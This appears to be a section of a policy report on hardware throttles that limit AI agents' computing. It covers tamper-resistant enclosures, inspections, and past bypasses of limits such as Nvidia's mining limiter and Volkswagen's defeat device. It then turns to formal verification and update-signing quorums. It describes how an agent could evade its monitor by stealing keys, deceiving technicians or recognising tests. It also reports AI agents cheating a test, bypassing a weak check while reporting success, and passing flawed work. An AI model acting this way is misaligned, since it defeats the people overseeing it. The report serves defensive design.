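Erasing the keys is a sufficient response for a bank, which mainly wants to keep them secret. A throttled chip might still compute without them. If the chip slows down when verdicts stop arriving, erasing the monitor's signing key would slow it, but an attacker who had opened the enclosure might go on to bypass the circuit that does the slowing. Petrie and Aarne therefore describe ways to destroy the chip itself:

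- A stored electrical charge could damage critical circuits. Engineers could add this to existing designs.
- Antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently when they receive a high voltage, could leave the chip in an unusable configuration. The chip's designers would have to build in thousands or millions of them from the start.
- A small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface could burn out essential parts. This is the most experimental option.

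They also consider deriving a secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, which is called a physically unclonable function. Damaging the enclosure would destroy the key, even without a battery. But generating the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors respond in milliseconds. Losing the key would also stop the chip only if the chip needs something the key decrypts, such as its firmware. A single leaked copy of the firmware could then unlock every chip an attacker had opened.

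False alarms do more harm in tamper detection than anywhere else in a throttle, since a mistaken tamper response may destroy a working chip. Some of the sensors measure temperature and voltage, which also vary with the chip's workload, so designers would have to make sure that the agent couldn't trigger the response by accident or on purpose.

#### Cooling and repairs

A coprocessor card gives off little heat, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to pass through the wall without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, and using radio measurements to detect changes in the foam's shape. Liquid could instead circulate in a closed loop inside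 the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop outside.

An enclosure that technicians can open for repairs is harder to secure. If each chip independently had a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with eight chips would have about a 34 per cent chance of at least one failure, and an enclosure around an NVL72, Nvidia's rack of 72 chips, would have about a 98 per cent chance. Petrie and Aarne propose including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay shut. This is easier in the NVL72, where the chips connect through central switches, than in Google's chip clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and one failure disrupts the routing.

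Small enclosures avoid most of this waste but must closely fit each chip design. Large ones, up to a sealed data centre, are quicker to develop, but they have more surface to defend, and an attacker who opens one gains access to every chip inside. Because a throttle may need sealing only around its monitor and control circuits, a small enclosure on the chip combined with an ordinary locked and sealed rack may be the most practical compromise.

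### How much protection is enough?

Ansari argues that the right protection depends on the adversary and distinguishes three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly attack software and firmware. Well-resourced non-state groups can mount selective physical attacks, such as measuring a chip's power use to deduce its keys or disturbing its voltage to corrupt a check. States have laboratories that can edit and probe individual circuits. Ansari would make evasion cost more than compliance for the first two groups and rely on detecting evasion by states afterwards.

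Even a state would struggle to edit the circuits of thousands of chips one by one. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious danger from states, because one hidden change at the factory could reach an entire production run. Ansari also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can resist middle-tier attacks with at most 40,000 transistors each, because protecting their cryptography against power measurements and voltage disturbances takes extra circuitry.

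The boundaries between the tiers look less firm after the interposer studies. Any company can afford a $159 device, so it is no longer safe to assume that commercial actors will attack only software. Key theft also scales, unlike circuit editing, because an attacker can use a key from one server to sign reports for others. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into any tier. It has no laboratory or factory access, but it may be better than most companies at finding software flaws, and a single helpful technician could give it some of the physical capabilities of a non-state group.

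Current AI chips would not meet even the middle standard. Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best available enclosures, but find it hard to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each device.

### Tamper evidence and inspections

Ansari favours tamper evidence backed by inspections. This is simpler to build than a tamper response because it probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne would adapt seals and round-the-clock cameras from nuclear monitoring, and data centres usually have the cameras already. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often replace technical mechanisms that aren't ready, and that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately.

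Seals are imperfect. Petrie and Aarne mention Cold War designs that people can apparently defeat, but they argue that it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Random inspections would probably catch tampering on that scale. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and somebody has tampered with 125 of the servers. Inspectors who check 30 servers at random have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that was tampered with, if every seal shows the damage. If somebody has tampered with a single server, the chance is only 2.4 per cent. Inspectors should therefore check the monitor's server and any machine that holds a signing key on every visit, because tampering with just one of them could defeat the throttle for the whole cluster.

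KU Leuven, the home university of some of the Battering RAM researchers, reports that their attack leaves no trace. If somebody removed the interposer before an inspector arrived, the inspector would find a normal server, and only a seal or a camera could show that somebody had been there.

The harder question is whether evidence helps if the damage is quick. At the speed assumed earlier for these 10,000 accelerators, they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and so reach the example cap of 10²⁴ operations in

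10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds

or just under three days. If somebody disabled the throttle right after a monthly inspection, the agent would have about ten times as long as it needed. A broken seal would then help to establish who was responsible, but it wouldn't prevent the training run.

Faster reporting would shorten the delay. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send frequent signals that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops sending them. If the throttle also slowed every chip whose signal was missing, an hourly signal would limit the agent to about an hour at full speed after a breach. But the sensors, the key that signs the signal and the slowing circuit would all need to be inside the protected enclosure. Otherwise, the person who opened the machine could keep sending the signals.

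Late evidence may also deter more than the earlier comparison with an AI suggested, because a physical attack needs a person. The agent may not care what inspectors discover next month, but a technician who expects to lose a job or face prosecution probably will. This deterrent fails if the agent has deceived the technician into seeing no reason to refuse. A provider could reduce that risk by requiring two people for any work on the monitor's server and having them confirm each work order with a colleague through a system the agent can't write to.

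## How earlier throttles and compliance checks were defeated

In 2021 Nvidia sold some gaming cards with a limit similar to a compliance throttle. The cards slowed down when they detected that their owner was mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose network then paid people for doing huge numbers of trial calculations called hashes. Many people could make money by defeating this limit, so its history gives some idea of how long a throttle might last on the rented cluster.

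### Nvidia's limits on mining

Miners were buying so many gaming cards that gamers couldn't get them. In response, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card would detect specific features of Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021. Nvidia later called the limit Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

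The first version of Nvidia's anti-mining throttle for the RTX 3060 lasted less than three weeks. In March, Nvidia itself released a developer driver, version 470.05, that lacked part of the throttling code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) explains that Nvidia couldn't undo the mistake because the driver carried the Nvidia signature that the cards checked for, had no expiry date, and had been copied by the time Nvidia withdrew it. If the driver had needed regular renewal, like the expiring licences proposed for AI chips, the mistake would have mattered only until the next renewal. The damage was limited because the driver ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and because some of its other checks for mining still worked.

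In May Nvidia began selling revised cards whose firmware doesn't work with older drivers. It also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, but not to those already sold, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia left its flagship, the RTX 3090, at full speed because the card's high price made it less popular with miners. Miners could still look for an older card or pay more for an RTX 3090, so the limit never met Anderson's requirement that a check always be invoked.

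Mining was fairly easy to detect. Smith (2021) notes in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* that Ethereum mining consists almost entirely of random memory reads, unlike games and even other kinds of computing. Smith had not seen the limit slow any other work on the RTX 3060, whereas Rahman and Tajdari's classifier sometimes mistook other work for AI training. LHR's later failures are therefore hard to blame on a rule too vague to enforce.

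Miners had a strong financial motive to defeat the throttle. In March 2021, an unthrottled RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit, by Smith's estimate. Halving the hash rate would have cost a miner with 1,000 such cards at least $2,500 a day. A single program that defeated the throttle could restore the lost profit for everyone who used it.

Such programs arrived in stages. In August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* reported that one of them had raised the hash rate from 50 per cent of normal to between 68 and 70 per cent, recovering up to two-fifths of the speed lost to the limit. Some miners also made full use of their cards by mining a second currency alongside Ethereum, apparently because the limit slowed only the work it detected.

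A complete bypass of Nvidia's mining limiter took about a year. NiceHash, a mining software company, announced one for some cards on 7 May 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Testers measured 117 million hashes a second on an RTX 3080 Ti, compared with 85–88 million before. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* adds that a couple of RTX 3060 owners saw no improvement.

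Nvidia put a third version of the limit on two cards it launched in 2022. It lasted less than five months. On 19 May NiceHash recovered 90 per cent of the cards' full speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). NiceHash said every card in the range was by then fully or 90 per cent unlocked, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022).

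A criminal group called Lapsus$ also wanted the limit removed. In February 2022 it broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have stolen more than a terabyte of data, including source code for drivers and firmware. It demanded the removal of LHR instead of money, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). The group also threatened to publish its own bypass, but arrests probably prevented this, according to PC Gamer. NiceHash's bypass came about ten weeks after the theft. The timing is suggestive, but it isn't evidence of a connection.

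Nvidia eventually dropped the limit. Ethereum stopped relying on mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia released a new driver on 12 October (Burnes, 2022, *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver*). The next day, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the driver removed the limit, though the release notes did not mention the change. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the removal by mining a currency closely related to Ethereum on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 75 million to over 103 million hashes a second.

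TechPowerUp thought Nvidia lifted its mining limit to clear old stock, while PC Gamer found this implausible because mining was no longer profitable. Nvidia had imposed the limit partly for its own benefit. According to Smith, it hoped to move miners to more expensive mining cards and to avoid a later flood of second-hand gaming cards. Once those reasons no longer applied, it could lift the limit without asking anyone. A regulator's throttle would need a second signature so that the chip maker could not lift it alone.

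One of those mining cards, the CMP 170HX, had a simpler limit. It is a version of Nvidia's A100 AI chip with much less computing power and only 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory. The card became potential electronic waste when Ethereum mining ended. In *FACEB13D exploit*, a talk on 13 September 2026, Krohn (2026) reported that independent researchers had restored its full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory. They could do this because the limits were in firmware, not in permanent fuses or defects on the chip.

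### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen evaded US limits on diesel emissions by installing software that recognised the regulators' laboratory test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while the test ran. To sell a car in the United States, a maker needs certification that the car meets the standards for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides, which harm people's health. Regulators based that certification on the laboratory test. Volkswagen did not tamper with the test, which measured emissions accurately, but its cars passed even though they did not meet the standards in normal driving.

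Volkswagen's software could recognise the emissions test because the test followed a fixed procedure. The software compared readings such as the car's speed and steering wheel position with that procedure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

About 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had the software, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. On the road, those with 2.0-litre engines emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and those with 3.0-litre engines up to nine times as much.

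Outsiders exposed the scheme by testing cars in conditions the software wasn't built to detect as a test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesels, two of them Volkswagens, on the road as well as in the laboratory. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* dates their analysis to 2014. The results puzzled regulators, who began to investigate. Volkswagen admitted the scheme in September 2015, after regulators demanded an explanation, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from CARB, California's air regulator.

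Even then, the full extent took two more months to emerge. The EPA's first notice covered only the 2.0-litre cars. In November it issued a second notice about recent 3.0-litre models, and Volkswagen officials then told the agency that every 3.0-litre diesel the company had sold in the United States since 2009 had the software.

So few test cars were enough to reveal the cheating because Volkswagen had put the same software in whole model ranges. If an agent evades its monitor on one cluster, at a time it chooses, testing another cluster might reveal nothing. The equivalent of a road test would measure the agent's ordinary work with an instrument that neither the agent nor the operator controls, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe. The throttle on the rented cluster at least checks ordinary work every ten minutes. A regulator that certified the agent in a separate test would face a harder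 version of Volkswagen's trick, because some AI models recognise tests without being programmed to.

The Volkswagen case is mixed evidence for Ansari's view that hardware that leaves evidence for later can restrain powerful actors. Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. But the risk of such penalties had not deterred the company, and regulators were still approving modifications to the cars in July 2018. The penalties also could not remove the pollution the cars had already emitted.

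### A games console that lasted 12 years

Microsoft's Xbox One, released in 2013, resisted attack for much longer than LHR. The console runs only software that Microsoft has signed, which prevents people from playing pirated games. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, a talk about how Microsoft secured the console, Chen (2019) said that hackers had modified every earlier console for piracy. Nobody had yet done so with the Xbox One after nearly six years.

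Microsoft assumed that the console's owner would attack it physically, so its engineers treated all data read from the hard drive, and even from main memory, as untrustworthy. Intel and AMD, by contrast, left physical attacks out of the threat model for their enclaves.

Microsoft also planned for parts of the software to fail. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference talk summary, describes separately protected layers and keys that change between versions, so that breaking one version doesn't give access to later ones. A small start-up program fixed in the chip was the only critical code outside this arrangement, and Microsoft surrounded it with circuits designed to detect power supply disturbances and other interference.

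In 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen defeated the protection by attacking that program. He used a fault attack, which deliberately causes hardware errors, to take control of the whole system. TechSpot (2026) calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update because the code is part of the chip. But the attack requires physical changes to each console and works only on the original model, not the later One S and One X, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*.

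The console may also have lasted because people had less reason to break it. Tyson, writing for Tom's Hardware, notes that most of its games are available on PCs in better quality. Notebookcheck reports that somebody published the start-up keys for Sony's newer PlayStation 5 at the end of 2025 and that Sony can't simply patch the consoles it has already sold, although the leak did not immediately let people run unauthorised software.

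### Comparing the cases

| | Lite Hash Rate | CMP 170HX | Volkswagen | Xbox One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | No Ethereum mining at full speed | Use for mining, not general computing | Nitrogen oxides within US standards | Only software signed by Microsoft |
| Monitor | Driver and firmware that recognise mining | None, since the limit was always on | Official laboratory test | Signature checks |
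| Throttle | Half the mining speed | Reduced computing power and memory | No certification for sale | Unsigned software doesn't run |
| Who wanted it gone | Miners and Lapsus$ | Owners of cards with no other use | The car maker | People who wanted pirated games; researchers |
| How long it held | Under three weeks, about a year and under five months for the three versions | At most five and a half years | Evaded from model year 2009; exposed in 2015 | About 12 years |
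| What failed | Nvidia's release process, then the limit itself | Protection of the firmware | A test that software could recognise | Start-up code fixed in the chip |

The Xbox One's record is encouraging for only part of a throttle. The console runs only software that Microsoft has approved, and checking a signature is an exact test of approval. The circuit that accepts signed verdicts on the rented cluster also checks signatures, so Microsoft's methods might protect it well. But the monitor has to judge behavior, as LHR and the emissions test did, and a signature check can't do that.

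Nvidia could presumably have made the CMP 170HX's limits much harder to reverse by burning them into the chip. A compliance throttle can't be entirely permanent, because it has to restore full speed when the agent complies. Its designers could still build the logic that checks verdicts permanently into the hardware and leave only the speed changeable. The drawback, as with the Xbox One, is that nobody can repair a flaw in permanent code.

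How far these attacks apply to an AI depends on the access each one needed. NiceHash's bypass was software that miners ran on computers they controlled, so an administrator agent would have comparable access and a guest agent would have less. The researchers who unlocked the CMP 170HX had physical access to the cards, as an operator would. An AI could not carry out the Xbox One attack without a person to alter the console.

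These durations are a poor guide to how long an AI agent would take. Miners risked little by trying again after a failed attempt, while an agent on the rented cluster would risk more. But OpenAI's agents found a universal cheat for their test within four hours, although that was a different and perhaps easier target than LHR. An AI agent might need far less time to do work that took mining programmers a year.

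These cases also don't show whether an AI would try to defeat a throttle. In all of them, people wanted the limit gone, and the mining programs and cars only did what those people had designed them to do. We also know only about the cases that became public, so we can't use them to estimate how often such limits fail. NiceHash announced its bypass because it wanted miners to use its software. An AI agent would have more reason to hide its bypass, as Volkswagen did for years, and a regulator would probably have to detect it through its own measurements.

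## Proofs, updates and signing keys over the life of the hardware

Permanent code, such as the Xbox One's start-up program, keeps its flaws for as long as the chip is in use. Engineers could make the code changeable so that they can fix it, but anyone who can change it can also remove the throttle. The choice would be much easier if engineers could prove the trusted code correct before shipping it.

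### What the seL4 proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that shares out the processor and memory and keeps programs apart. Its developers wrote a formal specification of the kernel and produced a computer-checked proof that its C code does only what the specification allows. On some processors, a further proof covers the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

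The seL4 project has also proved that, on some processors and if the system is set up correctly, a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or learn its information without permission. A monitor that shared a server with the agent would need all three protections, including guaranteed access to resources, which SEV-SNP and TDX don't provide.

Nobody has found a functional defect in the seL4 kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since its developers finished the main proof in 2009. The record and the proof together are better evidence than the record alone, because the proof gives a reason to expect no defects. But the developers have found defects in code the proof doesn't cover, including the versions of the kernel for multiple processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation hardware. The servers in a rented cluster would probably need support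 for both.

The proof also depends on several assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

| Assumption | Why it matters for a throttle |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct | They control entry to and exit from the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | Mior and the Xbox One attack both targeted start-up |
| The hardware works as modelled and nobody has tampered with it | An operator may have a reason to tamper |
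| Other devices don't misuse direct access to memory | AI chips and network cards have this access |
| The model includes every channel that could leak a secret | The developers know that it omits timing |

The assumption about other devices is probably the hardest to meet on an AI cluster. Developers would have to verify the driver of every device with direct access to memory, or put verified code between the driver and the hardware. Drivers for AI chips are large and change often. Guillotine, which also proposes a formally verified hypervisor, could avoid some of these assumptions by giving the hypervisor its own processor cores and memory.

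### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs for everything a powerful chip runs, including the AI. A developer would supply proof-carrying code, a program packaged with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the chip would not run any program whose proof failed. Checking a proof is simple even when finding it is extremely hard, and they cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long.

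They argue that nothing weaker than proof can control a very capable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a capable enough AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a mathematical model of the computer, but a proof that exists may still be too long for anyone to find. Even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

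Their proposals include a "throttled AI", whose chips need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep working. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its chips. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut the system down by withholding them. A "mortal AI" would have an expiry date in its code, after which compliant chips would refuse to run it. Unlike an expiring licence, which limits a chip, the expiry date would apply to every copy of the program, although a stolen copy would still run on any chip that didn't check the date.

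The agent on the rented cluster could not run on such hardware today. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most proof-carrying programs will not be neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. They hope AI tools will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Until that works, a regulator can apply their idea only to the throttle.

The throttle's control circuit is a good candidate because its rule is short. In the notation used for GAROTA, it is

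G{full speed → a valid verdict arrived in the last 600 seconds}

Engineers can't write a similar formula for "the agent does no harm". Tegmark and Omohundro answer this objection by arguing that proofs can bring large gains wherever a rule is easy to specify, such as a rule that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. Their argument applies to the control circuit but not to the verdicts it enforces.

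Critics also doubt that a proof can cover the physical world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. A proof about a throttle is more likely to fail because its model of the hardware leaves out known physics, such as the disturbance between memory cells that GPUThor exploits.

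Tegmark and Omohundro would treat a physical device as an approximate computation and calculate limits on the error. They would also like proof that a device's sensors can detect every physically possible attack. They suggest protected manufacturing and designs that are easy to inspect to deal with circuits hidden in a chip at the factory. These replies are mostly a research programme, which Tegmark and Omohundro present as challenges for others.

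Side channels outside the proof's model are less of a problem for a control circuit that stores only a public key, because it has no secret to leak. The monitor holds a secret signing key, so a proof of its code would not be enough if the agent could measure the monitor's timing.

### Proofs written by AI in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro conceded in 2023 that AI could not yet verify software automatically. AI has since become very good at this. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the statements of 4,257 lemmas, the intermediate results from which larger proofs are built, from Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. The model had up to thirty attempts at each lemma, with a proof checker returning any errors after each attempt, and it proved them all. Earlier automated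 systems had typically proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems they attempted, mostly on easier material.

Other projects have verified software that people already use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors at chosen entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled machine. A monitor needs a stronger guarantee because it can produce a wrong verdict without crashing.

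In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the machine code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging service. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a computer checks them. But people do have to trust the roughly 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor on which the proof rests. The proof does not cover side channels or key generation, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*.

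The result suggests that cost is no longer a good reason to leave a throttle's signature checks and control logic unverified. Engineers could also repeat the proof after each change. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses a language model to write proofs for seL4, partly to reduce the work of keeping them up to date as the kernel changes.

The proof checker then becomes an obvious target. Lean (2026), the project behind the checker DeepMind used, repaired two flaws in July that could have made the checker accept a false theorem. A researcher found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting that flaw required a malicious program running in the same process as the checker, and the flaw did not affect Lean's recommended method for checking untrusted proofs. The other flaw, which Lean repaired six days later, could make even the recommended method accept a false theorem.

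Lean now comes with several independent checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them under close human supervision and proved it consistent, and that Lean's official checker checked the proof. The developers also made a version in another programming language, so a fault in one compiler is unlikely to affect both. Using several checkers reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the researcher who found the second July flaw showed that one proof could exploit separate flaws in two checkers.

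Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write code and proofs, but not the proof checker. Lean's developers have relaxed that rule, with some justification, since they can compare the AI-written checker with others. A regulator could also use several checkers for a throttle, accepting a proof only if every checker accepted it.

### When an AI writes its own monitor

A company that uses one AI model for most of its programming may also use it to write the monitor. If the agent on the cluster is a copy of that model, the governed system has helped build its own monitor. This can be dangerous even if the model doesn't sabotage the monitor, because it might overlook a flaw while writing the code and find it later, when it has a reason to look.

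*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes what can go wrong even without such a motive. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, built verified programs to check answers from automated reasoning tools. They sometimes produced faulty work that passed all their own checks. In one case, the agents proved a program correct, but the part that displayed its result could print the wrong verdict. The project's other safeguards caught the problem. The paper concludes that only checks the agents can't influence count as evidence.

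*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes another project, in which AI agents wrote and verified low-level security software. Some defects survived because nobody had specified the relevant property. For example, one routine for deriving keys put data in the wrong order and still passed every proof requirement. An agent also bypassed a weak check and reported success.

Formal proof is still one of the better defences here, because a correct proof of the right property is just as good if a hostile system wrote it. People should therefore write or closely review the specification, and keep it and the checker out of reach of the agent writing the proof. Kan and colleagues' system, for instance, rejects an attempt if the agent has altered or dropped the lemma it was supposed to prove.

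None of this helps much with a learned detector, because there is no complete specification to prove it against. For the detector, a regulator might want a model from a different developer, and tests that the governed system has never been exposed to.

### Who can sign an update

Even a proven throttle will need updates, because the proof's assumptions can fail and the monitor may have to recognise new disguises. AI makes these updates more urgent. Anthropic's verification team writes that AI can now easily find and exploit software bugs, and the team's own proofs uncovered some that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) extends the search to logic bugs, in which a program breaks the implicit rules of its design without necessarily crashing. Such bugs are the most likely to make a monitor approve something it shouldn't.

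Defenders can use the same tools, and they can start before they ship the hardware. After it ships, they are at a disadvantage because a published repair reveals roughly where the flaw was, and an agent on an unpatched machine can read about it too. AMD, for example, was still sending server makers firmware for Mior months after it listed the update.

Whoever can sign updates can remove the throttle, by accident or on purpose. Nvidia did it by accident when it signed and released a driver without part of its mining limit. An agent that obtained the update key could do more damage than one that forged a single verdict, because it could replace the software that checks every verdict.

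#### Sharing the key

A quorum divides this power among several people by requiring a minimum number of signatures for an update. Suppose seven people hold keys and five must sign, as Guillotine requires for relaxing a model's isolation. If an agent had a 5 per cent chance of deceiving or corrupting each person, it would have about a 6 in a million chance of getting five signatures, compared with 5 per cent if one person held the key.

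The quorum must also be able to act quickly. If each keyholder is unreachable 10 per cent of the time, at least five of the seven will be available about 97 per cent of the time. Requiring all seven signatures would reduce this to 48 per cent, which is a serious problem when an urgent repair is waiting.

These figures assume that the keyholders judge each update independently, but they would not if they all relied on the same AI-written review. People may also weaken the arrangement for convenience. Tegmark and Omohundro mention that, for 15 years, the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

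They suggest putting the rules for changing rules into hardware as well, in what they call provable meta-contracts. A meta-contract could specify the voting procedure for an update and require each update to carry a proof that the new software still slows the chip when no valid verdict arrives. Even a corrupted quorum could not then remove that property, but nobody could remove it for a good reason either, such as to correct a mistake in the original rule.

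#### Preventing a return to old versions

Every flawed version that the authority signed still has a valid signature. Rollback protection stops an attacker from reinstalling one, usually by numbering each version and having the chip refuse any version with a number lower than the highest it has accepted. The chip has to store that highest number where software can't reset it.

A chip that burns a fuse for each security update may run out of fuses. With 100 unused fuses, it could accept monthly updates for more than eight years, but weekly updates for less than two. Faster discovery of flaws could therefore use up a chip's protected updates while it is still in service.

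Rollback protection also does nothing if the operator never installs the new version. A regulator could solve this by refusing to renew a chip's licence until the chip attests that it is running current firmware. An operator who kept an old version would then end up with slow chips.

#### Making updates public

The chip could also refuse any update missing from a public log like the one Apple keeps for its AI servers. A waiting period would give outsiders time to object before an update took effect.

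A waiting period works poorly for urgent repairs, especially if attackers can learn from the log where to look for the flaw. One compromise would be to let updates that only tighten the throttle take effect at once and delay any that loosen it. Someone would have to classify each update, and a flawed repair can loosen the throttle unintentionally. A machine-checked proof could show whether an update to the control circuit only tightens the throttle, but probably couldn't do the same for the monitor's detector.

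### Keys that outlast their cryptography

Signatures become easier to forge as mathematics and computers improve. For example, engineers once relied widely on RSA signatures with 1024-bit keys and now consider them too weak. A software service can change its methods through an update, as Signal did when it adopted cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers.

A chip can't do this if its public key and signature algorithm are permanent circuits, as in Petrie's security blocks. Anyone who learned to forge signatures for that key could issue licences for every chip that uses it. A proof that the circuit checks signatures correctly wouldn't prevent this, because the forged signatures would be valid under the algorithm.

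Designers could require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. This needs more circuitry, and if either private key were lost, the chip would stop working when its licence expired. Designers could instead make the key replaceable, but then whoever authorises the replacement controls the throttle. For a chip with a working life of about five years, two permanent algorithms with long keys are probably safer, provided that the authority can keep both private keys safe for that long.

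### The off-switch as a vulnerability

Nvidia opposes built-in controls altogether, and said so publicly in August 2025 with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It worries that a mechanism for disabling a chip gives criminals and hostile states something to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law makes a similar case against the Chip Security Act. It cites Clipper, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, which only one commercial phone ever used. Officials repeatedly described Clipper as secure, but in 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major design flaw.

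Petrie and colleagues, who proposed the guarantee processor, would publish its design and the rules it enforces. Buyers and rival governments could then look for hidden functions, and owners would know in advance what could restrict their chips. This is a good answer to the fear of secret backdoors. An AI could study the published design too, but it may have weeks to learn how the throttle works anyway, so a throttle that relied on secrecy would be weak.

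Openness only partly answers the objection, because a disclosed off-switch can still fall into the wrong hands. The harm depends on the design. If chips slow down when they receive a signed order, anyone who steals the signing key can slow all of them. If chips run only while they have a licence, a stolen licensing key lets the thief keep chips running, but not stop chips that the real authority continues to license. To stop those, an attacker would have to block or destroy the licence servers. A stolen update key is dangerous under either design.

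Nvidia is right that a throttle gives attackers a target on every chip that has one, and that target becomes more valuable as the chips become more essential. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous an unthrottled agent would be, which we can't determine from an engineering argument about chips.

### What US law requires

As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and US law did not require AI chips to have a throttle. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just endorsed adding the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence legislation (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. Congress has passed the defence legislation every year for more than half a century,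 so the Act will probably become law in some form.

The requirements of the *Chip Security Act* have loosened since its introduction. The original bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have made the Commerce Department require location checks on covered chips within 180 days. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March 2026 version that allows a year and accepts other methods, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site. Rehman objects that a buyer could hide evidence before a scheduled visit. Representative Bill Huizenga's June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) began with an assessment of possible mechanisms.

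Even if the Act passed, it would do little for a compliance throttle because it deals only with where chips are. The March version also applies only to chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would not normally cover a cluster in the United States.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip. A chip maker could still add a throttle voluntarily, though a regulator could not use the Act to demand one.

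On 30 November, Faisal reports, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The software monitors chips but does not throttle them, and Nvidia remains in charge of its updates.
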